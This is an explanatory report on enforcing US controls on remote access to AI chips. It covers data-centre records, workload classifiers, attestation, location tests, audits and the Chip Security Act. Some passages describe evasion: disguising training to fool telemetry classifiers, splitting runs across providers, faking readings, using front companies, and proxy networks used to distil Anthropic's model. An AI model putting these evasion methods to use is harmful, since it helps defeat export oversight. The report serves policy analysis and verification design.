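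According to Anthropic, the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access to AI models. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not necessarily make any single account stand out.

These accounts presumably presented valid credentials, since Claude answered their requests. Anthropic attributed the activity by comparing network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. For Moonshot, Anthropic matched data from the requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Network addresses were therefore useful alongside other evidence, though a single address would have shown little.

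This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, and the company supports export controls. It says it has high confidence in the attributions but does not publish the data behind them. The general finding that a login check does not reveal a reseller's customers is unsurprising, so it is easier to accept than the exact numbers or the attribution of each campaign.

Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which it says were the routes people exploited most often. This should help against invented customers, because twenty thousand accounts would be much harder to assemble if each needed a different person with a genuine passport. But a proxy service with a real business and real employees could still pass.

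The comparison with rented chips has limits. A large training run needs many chips that work closely together, so a restricted company would gain little from thousands of small accounts scattered among other customers and would do better with one respectable tenant like Merbau. An operator with a few large tenants can examine each of them closely. But Anthropic could study the requests it received, which an operator that rents out bare metal normally cannot do.

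## What logs can show about use and beneficiary

A login record shows that somebody opened a session in a tenant's account. To learn what the tenant then did with the machines, the operator has to check other records, most of which are kept for billing and maintenance.

### The records a data centre keeps

| Record | What it shows | How long companies usually keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Who agreed to pay, for what, and who paid | Five to seven years, mainly because of tax law |
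| Account actions | Which account ordered, started, restarted or deleted something | Three months to a little over a year |
| Job-scheduler entries | Which user started which program, on how many chips, for how long | Months or years, until someone deletes them |
| Machine allocation | Which physical machines a customer had, and when | As long as the billing records |
| Network volumes | How much data moved, when, and between which addresses | Days to months |
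| Chip telemetry | How busy, hot and power-hungry each chip was | Days or weeks in full detail, longer as averages |
| Power draw | How much electricity a machine, rack or hall used | Months or years |

These periods are typical settings, and an operator can change most of them. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, deletes its readings after 15 days by default.

Each company keeps the contracts and invoices for its own deals. Who holds the other records depends on the kind of rental:

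| Record | Colocation | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed training or a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account actions | Customer | Operator for orders and restarts, customer for logins | Operator for orders and restarts, customer for logins | Operator |
| Job-scheduler entries | Customer | Customer | Customer | Operator |
| Machine allocation | Customer | Operator | Operator | Operator |
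| Network volumes | Customer, and the landlord if it supplies the connection | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Chip telemetry | Customer | Customer, with a few readings for the operator | Usually the customer, if it has whole chips | Operator |
| Power draw | Landlord and customer | Operator | Operator | Operator |

With a reseller in between, the customer's name appears only in the reseller's records.

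### One training run, record by record

Suppose Merbau Compute, the invented Singapore company, trains its speech model for 30 days on the five hundred bare-metal machines in Johor, each with eight H100s.

The operator's inventory shows that Merbau received 500 machines on 1 March. From this, the operator can calculate the capacity, 63.3 million TPP, and an upper limit on total computation. If all 4,000 chips ran at peak speed for the full 30 days, they would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. At a more realistic 40% of peak, they would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴, but the operator needs telemetry or power readings to know which figure is closer to the actual total.

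If Merbau then sends its 80 terabytes of training data over the network, the operator sees a large inbound transfer and its source address. If someone carries the data in on hard drives, as the four engineers from Beijing did in 2025, the transfer does not appear in the network logs, and the visitors' book may be the only record of it.

The engineer then starts the job. The scheduler records her username, the program's name and the number of machines. On bare metal, the scheduler belongs to Merbau, so the operator sees only that power use climbs to roughly 5 megawatts, at about 10 kilowatts per machine, and stays high for a month with little outside network traffic.

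On 31 March power use drops. Soon afterwards 40 gigabytes of data, which might be the finished model, go to a storage service in Singapore. The transfer takes 32 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Merbau pays the operator's bill for 2.88 million chip-hours.

The operator's records lead only to Merbau, and keeping them longer wouldn't change that. To link Merbau to the company in Shenzhen, an investigator would need contracts, evidence of the payments that funded Merbau's own, or someone willing to talk.

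The remote-access rule calls for commercial records about customers, while Malaysia plans to collect physical data from data centres. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that they will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could show that a data centre imported more chips than it uses, perhaps because some have left the country, but it would not identify the tenants.

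### Training, inference or something else

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies help governments oversee advanced AI by keeping records and verifying what customers do. The three parts of verification were identity checks, compute accounting (adding up how much computation a customer uses) and workload classification (working out what kind of computation it is).

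The usual categories of computing work are training, inference and everything else. In training, a program runs data through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters (the optimizer update). It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Inference means running a finished model, which needs only the forward pass. Everything else includes weather simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

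The threshold in § 744.24 doesn't depend on which of these a customer does. Classification matters when permission depends on purpose, as under the exception for recommender systems or a licence that allows only inference. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC, reports that Moonshot was in talks to lease 8,000 or more chips in Europe for inference and was also interested in capacity for training. An operator that agreed only to inference would want a way to check that the chips weren't being used for training.

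One method is to read the chips' own counters. Earlier researchers had distinguished AI work from other computing when nobody was trying to hide it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also tested disguised training. The study took nine readings a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised as something else. None of the readings contains the customer's data or code.

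Their classifier, a program that learned from labelled examples, correctly sorted 98.2% of the 30-second windows into training and other work. It mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari also left each chip model out of the examples in turn and tested the classifier on the omitted model. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% for every model.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Some runs mixed training with large amounts of inference, slowed the chip down or imitated cryptocurrency mining. A classifier built without examples of disguised runs missed most or all of the training in some of them. Once it was given examples of other disguises, it caught an average of 95.2% of training hidden by a kind not among its examples. The rate fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader could study the classifier's workings. One such evader ran a copy of the classifier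 alongside the job and switched to other work whenever the copy's output pointed towards training.

The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, which is encouraging for large runs. But the largest tests used eight chips, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. A real cluster has thousands of chips and much more varied customers, so error rates there could be quite different.

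Storage is also a practical problem. Nine readings a second from each of Merbau's 4,000 chips would produce about 93 billion readings in 30 days. An operator that replaced them with hourly averages would still know how much energy the run used, but would lose the second-by-second pattern that helps to identify training.

### Whose readings they are

The results hold only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system beneath them. On bare metal the tenant controls the operating system too, so it could send the operator readings from an old inference job while it trains a model. An operator that wanted to deceive a government could do the same. Rahman and Tajdari propose having the hardware protect and sign the readings.

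In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the electricity ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 930 genuine traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, plus 680 traces of disguised training.

The classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, when power use briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, testing each on a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters, with inference run between updates.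 The classifier caught it 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% once they added a rule that detects the dip in power.

Disguise also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At those rates, Merbau's 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days.

A probe like this needs someone inside the data centre whom the operator cannot overrule. The test also made the task easier because every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. In a very large run, updates may be more than five seconds apart, and an inspector would then have to record for longer. The models tested had at most 21 billion parameters and ran on a single chip.

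In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looked for signals that might remain usable even if nobody can trust the machine or the chip. The method measures how long calculations and memory operations take, since other work on the same chip delays them. These delays can indicate that a chip is busy, but an inspector would need more evidence to identify training.

None of these classifiers has a category for recommender systems. A recommender also has to be trained, so "training" can be the correct label for both a permitted system and a prohibited one. To tell them apart, the operator would need to see the customer's code or data, or at least its job records.

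### Why most flags would be false

Suppose 20 of an operator's 10,000 tenants secretly work for restricted companies. The operator's test detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | In scope | Not in scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 18 | about 200 | about 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,780 | about 9,782 |

Only 18 of the 218 flagged tenants, or about 8%, are in scope. The test is still useful, because a flagged tenant is about 40 times as likely to be in scope as one picked at random. But cutting off every flagged tenant would cut off about eleven out-of-scope tenants for each one in scope.

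The operator could run a second check on the 218 tenants. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, it would flag about 16 of the 18 in-scope tenants and four of the 200 others, so four out of five remaining tenants would be in scope. Requesting client contracts is a better second check than measuring power again, because an innocent company with an unusual training run would probably fail both power measurements for the same reason.

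A workload classifier would do worse than the test in this example because it detects training, and most companies that train models are not working for China. If 1,000 of the tenants train models, including all 20 in scope, a perfect classifier would flag all 1,000, and 98% of them would be innocent.

### What encryption hides

Customers encrypt their data on its way to the data centre and in storage, so the operator can't read the files. It can still see their approximate size, when they moved and the address at the other end of the connection.

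Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a program is working on it, because the program has to decrypt the data first. Confidential computing closes most of this gap by using features of the processor and the AI chip to stop even the operator's own software from reading a customer's data while it is in use. A hospital might want this for patient records, and an AI company might want it to keep a model from the operator's staff.

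If Merbau rented virtual machines, confidential computing would keep the operator from finding the Dubai start-up's name in the code. The operator would still know that Merbau had 4,000 chips for 30 days, how much power they used, and how much data went in and out. These are the records that matter for the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so an operator can offer confidential computing and still count the chips.

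### When a customer splits the job

Merbau could instead rent 500 H100s from each of eight providers. Each would supply 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the total would still be 63.3 million. Each provider's records would be accurate but would show only a medium-sized job.

If all eight clusters train the same model, they have to exchange updates. For a 40-gigabyte model, each provider might see bursts of about that size leave and arrive at regular intervals. This pattern is suspicious, but backups can look much the same, and a relay could hide the other providers' addresses. If Merbau runs separate experiments at each site and combines the results later, there may be no such traffic. It could also use one provider at a time, moving a saved copy of the model to the next, so that each would see only a few days of a much longer run.

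Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's (2025) argument that authorities can detect split training runs. They point out that this depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. Someone also has to combine the providers' records. A shared customer name, owner or bank account would make the records fairly easy to combine. If the company in Shenzhen used a different front company with each provider, even a complete set of usage logs would show eight unrelated customers.

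### Logs that show later changes

An operator under investigation has an obvious reason to edit its logs. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different string. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values. Suppose entry 1 assigns 500 machines to Merbau, entry 2 records the start of a job, and entry 3 records its end. If the operator later changes 500 to 50, the first hash changes, and so do the second and third.

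Chaining the log's hashes helps only if someone else already has a copy of a later hash. Otherwise the operator can rewrite the log, recalculate every hash and present a consistent chain. The operator could, for example, send the latest hash to its chip supplier or a regulator every night. The recipient would learn nothing about the customers from it, but could later check that nobody had altered the entries up to that night.

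The hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. If the operator records "inference" during a training run, the hashes protect the false entry as well as they would a true one. The chain also cannot reveal a job that the operator never logged. An inspector might discover the missing job by comparing the log with the electricity bill, because 500 busy machines use about 5 megawatts whether or not the operator logs the job.

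### The accusations about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in the Trump administration, accused the company on 22 July of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

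In the second accusation, Kratsios did not say that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand. However, Stan (2026), in *White House*, summarised his claims as the use of banned chips to build K3, and added that Nvidia's boss disagreed. The word "acquired" is also unclear. If Moonshot bought the servers, the older controls on chips for Chinese companies would have been at issue, but if it rented them in July, it did so before the remote-access rule.

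The US government does not appear to have published any evidence for the claim about Thailand, such as an invoice, an allocation record or the name of the data centre. It may well have such evidence and want to protect its sources. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting, neither of which would require the government to publish its evidence.

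The replies mostly concerned distillation. Moonshot did not immediately comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said China respects intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry later rejected the distillation claim (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Researchers in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, but their criticism doesn't show whether the servers in Thailand existed.

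Other reports make it harder to say where K3 came from. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot trains and runs its Kimi models, including K3, on about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's purchasing also told Bloomberg that the company had access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through South-East Asia, though it was unclear whether it rented or bought them. This gives some support to the accusation about Thailand, but the source is anonymous and the report does not connect the Blackwell chips to K3.

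In a separate case, public filings with regulators in Beijing named Moonshot as the renter of 32 servers in China with Nvidia B300 chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens*. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* adds that the filings valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. Moonshot disputed the filings' accuracy, and after Bloomberg asked about them, they no longer mentioned the company. A hash chain would have proved that someone changed the filings, but it would not have shown which version was true.

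Even if accurate, the original filings could not confirm the claim about Thailand, because the servers were in a different country and Moonshot signed the contracts in August, after releasing K3.

| Claim | Who made it | Published evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot used GB300 servers in Thailand, probably for training | Kratsios | None found | No immediate comment from Moonshot |
| Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3 | Kratsios | None found | The Chinese government rejected it |
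| Moonshot trains and runs Kimi on about 20,000 chips from Alibaba | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg | None found | Alibaba denied supplying H200s |
| Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in China | Filings in Beijing, through Bloomberg | The filings, which later changed | Moonshot disputed their accuracy |

Because Moonshot has published K3's parameters, investigators could test the claim in a way that isn't possible with a private model. If an operator in Thailand had kept a hash of a file that left its data centre before Moonshot released the model, and the hash matched one of the published files, that would be strong evidence that K3 had been on the operator's machines.

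## Checking the operator's account with attestation, location tests and audits

The operator produces nearly all the records of a rental in Johor. It writes the logs, keeps the list of who has which machine and files the contracts, so a US official cannot easily tell accurate records from invented ones. The official needs evidence that the operator could not have made up, which can come from a secret key inside each chip, the time a signal takes to reach the machine, or an inspector's visit.

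### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip or machine about its own identity and configuration, which someone can check from afar. Suppose BIS wants to check one chip in Johor:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key that is designed never to leave it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
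2. BIS sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip measures its firmware (its built-in software) and its security settings. The measurement is a set of hashes.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the challenge together with its private key.
5. BIS checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge. It then compares the hashes with reference values, which the manufacturer publishes for approved firmware.

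The challenge prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. A genuine chip with altered firmware would fail the comparison with the reference values.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service does much of this. According to NVIDIA (2026), an open-source program on each server collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. That service compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants.

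Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 can authenticate itself, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but an operator could not use Fleet Intelligence to prove that its H100s are genuine.

It also matters who receives the result. Fleet Intelligence shows it on the customer's dashboard, and the customer can download it as a report. If the operator then emails the report to BIS, BIS is relying on a document from the operator. BIS would learn more if it sent the challenge and checked the signed answer itself.

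Attestation depends on the private key staying secret, because anyone who steals it can sign false statements on an ordinary computer. The operator, however, has the hardware in its building for years. In 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. The attack shows that physical possession greatly helps a forger, although the extracted keys were not the ones inside Nvidia's chips.

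### From the machine to its renter

BIS might learn from a successful check that a genuine chip with a particular certificate ran approved firmware at two o'clock, but it would learn nothing about Merbau Compute, the invented Singapore company that rents the machine.

To connect the two, BIS needs an allocation record, such as "Merbau had chip 8841 from 1 to 31 March". The operator writes this record and could put the wrong name next to a genuine chip. The record is more trustworthy if someone else takes part. For example, Merbau could sign a list of the chips it received, and the chip supplier could keep a copy. The operator could then no longer replace Merbau's name on its own, though the two could still agree to lie.

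Confidential computing could provide further evidence. It hides a customer's data from the operator and lets the processor measure the software that the customer starts in a protected virtual machine. The processor's signed report can also include a little extra data, such as Merbau's public key. If the measured software included a metering program that BIS had approved, the program could count chips and hours and sign the total. BIS could then check the count without seeing Merbau's model or trusting the operator's logs.

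Merbau would have to agree to run the program, and BIS would have to make sure that no other software used the chips without being metered. This would be especially difficult on bare metal, where Merbau chooses the operating system. Even if all of this worked, BIS would have a very good record of what Merbau used, but the company in Shenzhen that paid for the training run would not appear in it, because it has no key on the machine.

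### Measuring distance by delay

A location test uses attestation together with a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends a challenge to the chip and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres.

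| Round-trip time | Greatest distance in ordinary fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 38 ms | 3,800 km | 5,700 km |

A cautious tester would use the last column, because radio links carry signals at almost the full speed of light.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over ordinary fibre, or about 25 at the speed of light in a vacuum. An answer within 8 milliseconds rules out Shanghai. A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Johor to answer more quickly, but without the chip's private key the decoy would have to wait for a signature from Shanghai.

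A slow answer is much less informative than a fast one. An answer after 45 milliseconds could come from Shanghai, or from Johor over a congested connection. The delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and five milliseconds of signing adds 500 kilometres to the maximum distance calculated for fibre. A tester can repeat the measurement, keep the fastest answer and add landmarks in other places. If the answers stay slow, an inspection is the sensible response, because the delay alone doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

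Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. This method reveals less about their exact location, and a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia. A location test could have shown that something was wrong. A smuggler would probably have disconnected the servers from the testing service, but then the warning sign would have been that the chips stopped responding.

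A location test does not detect remote access, because the chip stays where it should be. The landmark's signal travels to the machine in Johor and back without passing through the customer's connection, so the round trip takes the same 8 milliseconds whether the tenant is a Malaysian hospital or a company in Shenzhen. A data centre could therefore rent all its chips to Chinese companies and still pass the test.

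A tester could also time the customer's connection to estimate its location. But if the customer connected through a rented machine in Singapore, the test would locate that machine instead of the customer. Even the customer's true location would not show where its parent company has its headquarters.

### What Nvidia's tracking software does so far

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* explains that the software would use the chip's confidential-computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the software could not control the chips and that the chips had no remote "kill switch".

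Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where the chips are, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

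Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a large trial, but it covers only a small fraction of the chips the company has sold. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has given neither a start date for the requirement nor the method auditors will use to verify locations. The method matters because a location that an operator types into a form is still only the operator's claim.

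The software also cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to TechCrunch, as cited by Korea JoongAng Daily. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Someone has to compare the chips that respond with a list of the chips that should. If a supplier shipped 4,000 chips to Johor and 3,900 respond, the operator has to account for the other 100, which might be broken, in storage or smuggled to Shanghai.

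### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make a check of this kind compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require "chip security mechanisms" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach both this act and the AI Overwatch Act to the pending defence bill. Eastland reports that the package's three chip measures, including this one, had changed very little in the negotiations.

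The most detailed guide to its contents is a version that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June, though the final text may differ. It gives the Department one year from enactment to impose the requirement and accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories on site
- regular confirmations that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that the Department considers reliable
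- location tests using a landmark server
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The bill calls the second kind "attestations", but these are company statements, unrelated to the signed measurements a chip produces. A US company could use this option only if it kept secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company in Johor might therefore meet the requirement with a declaration, while its Malaysian competitor would have to accept location tests or inspections.

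Huizenga's version would not direct the Department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

The Act would do little about renting. The Department would first study how to find out whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion to a destination of concern. The Department could also keep a record of each chip's location and "current end-user", but this may not identify the tenant, whom an official investigating a rental would want to find. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, which for a rented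 chip could well mean the operator.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is stronger evidence that at least the software is feasible.

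It is less certain whether the checks would withstand deliberate cheating. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location technology can be brittle and is untested at scale, and that methods in which a device reports its own position are easy to fool. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than special hardware would be, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. I find this convincing for large clusters, unless the smuggler can reuse one trick on every chip.

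The checks should be fairly cheap for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate excludes what chipmakers and operators would spend on the mechanisms. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found location tests to be the cheapest of the main options.

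### What inspectors and auditors can check

An inspector can see things that no software reports, such as an empty rack. Inspections are effective but expensive (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*), so they suit high-risk cases best. A video tour costs less but is easier to stage, and AI can now produce convincing fake footage.

The inspector can check a random sample of the machines instead of all of them. Suppose she arrives in Johor with the supplier's list of 500 servers, picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers. If 25 of the 500 are missing, she has a 93% chance of picking at least one of them. If only five are missing, the chance falls to 41%.

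An inspector also has to confirm that the servers are real. US prosecutors allege that a smuggling network used replicas to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica with a convincing label might fool someone who only counts boxes, but without a working chip it cannot sign a fresh challenge. Attestation and inspection therefore work better together, since the inspector can also check the hardware for signs of tampering.

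Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but is right on the practical point that inspections should be random or at short notice, because an operator with enough warning can move evidence off the site. Remote access is even easier to hide, because the operator can close a tenant's account the day before the visit. The inspector therefore needs records from the preceding months as well as a count on the day.

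To check who has been using the machines, an auditor could work through the records like this:

1. Add up the chips that the operator says it has rented out and compare the total with the power readings.
2. Choose some tenants at random and compare each one's contract, invoices and allocation records.
3. Contact those tenants directly, using details that the auditor has found independently, and ask what they are computing and for whom.
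4. Ask for the contracts with their own clients.

Suppose five of an operator's 100 tenants secretly work for restricted companies. If the auditor picks 20 tenants at random, there is a 68% chance that she picks at least one of the five, but she might not recognise that tenant from its own contracts. Merbau's contract with the Dubai start-up might be in order, and she would then need to see the start-up's contract with the company in Shenzhen. The operator can give her access to its own files, but it can promise access to Merbau's only if Merbau has agreed to this in the rental contract. Neither company can promise access to the start-up's files.

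In the Megaspeed investigation, officials combined the on-site check with other evidence. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its "direct or indirect sales" to the company and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that his company studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, Tom's Hardware reports. If that is right, it is good evidence against smuggling, but it does not show whether Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies remotely, because chips rented that way stay in place and would still be counted.

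### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Avellar writes that BIS, the exporting company or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could do this work. BIS has few staff for the number of chips abroad, and would still have few if Congress granted the $450 million that the administration requested for the 2027 fiscal year. No accreditation system for independent auditors exists yet.

The exporter knows the hardware best and can refuse further sales to an operator that won't cooperate, but it also earns money from that operator. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the board and to Huang. Korea JoongAng Daily reports doubts about the officer's independence, including from a management professor who expects the role to be largely ceremonial.

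An outside auditor has a similar conflict of interest if the operator chooses and pays it, because an auditor that finds too many problems may not get the next contract. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a package of changes that included random assignment to factories, payment from a central fund and repeat checks on some of their work. BIS could partly remedy the conflict by building the same features into an accreditation system, with operators paying into a common fund, but the host state would still have to let the auditors in.

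### Verifiable records of computing work

Researchers have also proposed ways to check what a customer computed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of a model's parameters that an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps the training data, the code and regular copies of the model. The inspector then picks part of the run, repeats the training from one of these copies, and checks whether the result matches the next copy and the chips' snapshots.

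Suppose Merbau had saved a copy every hour during its 30-day run on 4,000 chips. The run would have 720 one-hour parts. Repeating 20 of them would take 80,000 chip-hours, or about 2.8% of the original 2.88 million. If Merbau had invented a tenth of the parts, the inspector would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one invented part. At 40 gigabytes each, the copies would take up 28.8 terabytes, which a customer of this size could easily afford.

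Repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always give the same numbers, because small rounding differences build up. An inspector has to allow for these differences, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes. The inspector also needs access to the code and data, so the developer would probably insist on a secure facility that both sides trust.

In return, the inspector would learn much more than she could from power readings. She could, for example, distinguish a recommender system from a language model, which matters for the exception in the remote-access rule. But the record would cover only the computation, so it would look the same whether the finished model went to Dubai or Shenzhen.

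These designs are far from routine use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) examine security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually combine these to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology still needs building or serious testing. Avellar considers only methods that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. She suggests checking what a customer uses the chips for by comparing its declaration with corporate records and other public information.

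## When the host state's law or another state's law stands in the way

An operator can show its files to an auditor or a chip supplier only if the law allows it. This matters because the remote-access rule requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers, and suppliers may have to pass the answers to BIS.

Suppose an operator in Johor orders servers from a US manufacturer, and the manufacturer asks who owns the operator's customers. One customer is Tembusu, the invented Singapore company with two Chinese founders and a large shareholder in Shenzhen. Malaysian, Singaporean and Chinese law may all affect what the operator can tell the manufacturer. If the data centre were in Frankfurt, European law would too.

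The rule makes little allowance for such laws. According to National Law Review, an operator raises the same red flag whether it is unable or unwilling to answer.

### What the manufacturer is asking for

| Kind of data | Example from Tembusu's file | Main limit on disclosure | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | The Shenzhen fund owns 40% | Confidentiality clause in the contract | Yes |
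| Personal data | The founders' names and passports | Data-protection law | Partly |
| Usage records | 1,600 chips since March; an engineer's login times | Contract, and data-protection law if a record identifies a person | The number of chips |
| Customer content | Training data, code and the finished model | Contract, trade-secret law and sometimes data-protection law | No |

The operator could answer much of the question without naming anyone. It could write that a fund in Shenzhen owns 40% and that two people living in Singapore own 15% each. Checking the founders against US lists of restricted parties requires their names, but the operator could do the check itself and report the result.

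The most immediate obstacle is probably the confidentiality clause. If the operator promised to keep Tembusu's details secret and then discloses them, Tembusu could sue for breach of contract. These clauses often allow disclosures "required by law", but it is uncertain whether a Malaysian court would count a US regulation that binds the manufacturer.

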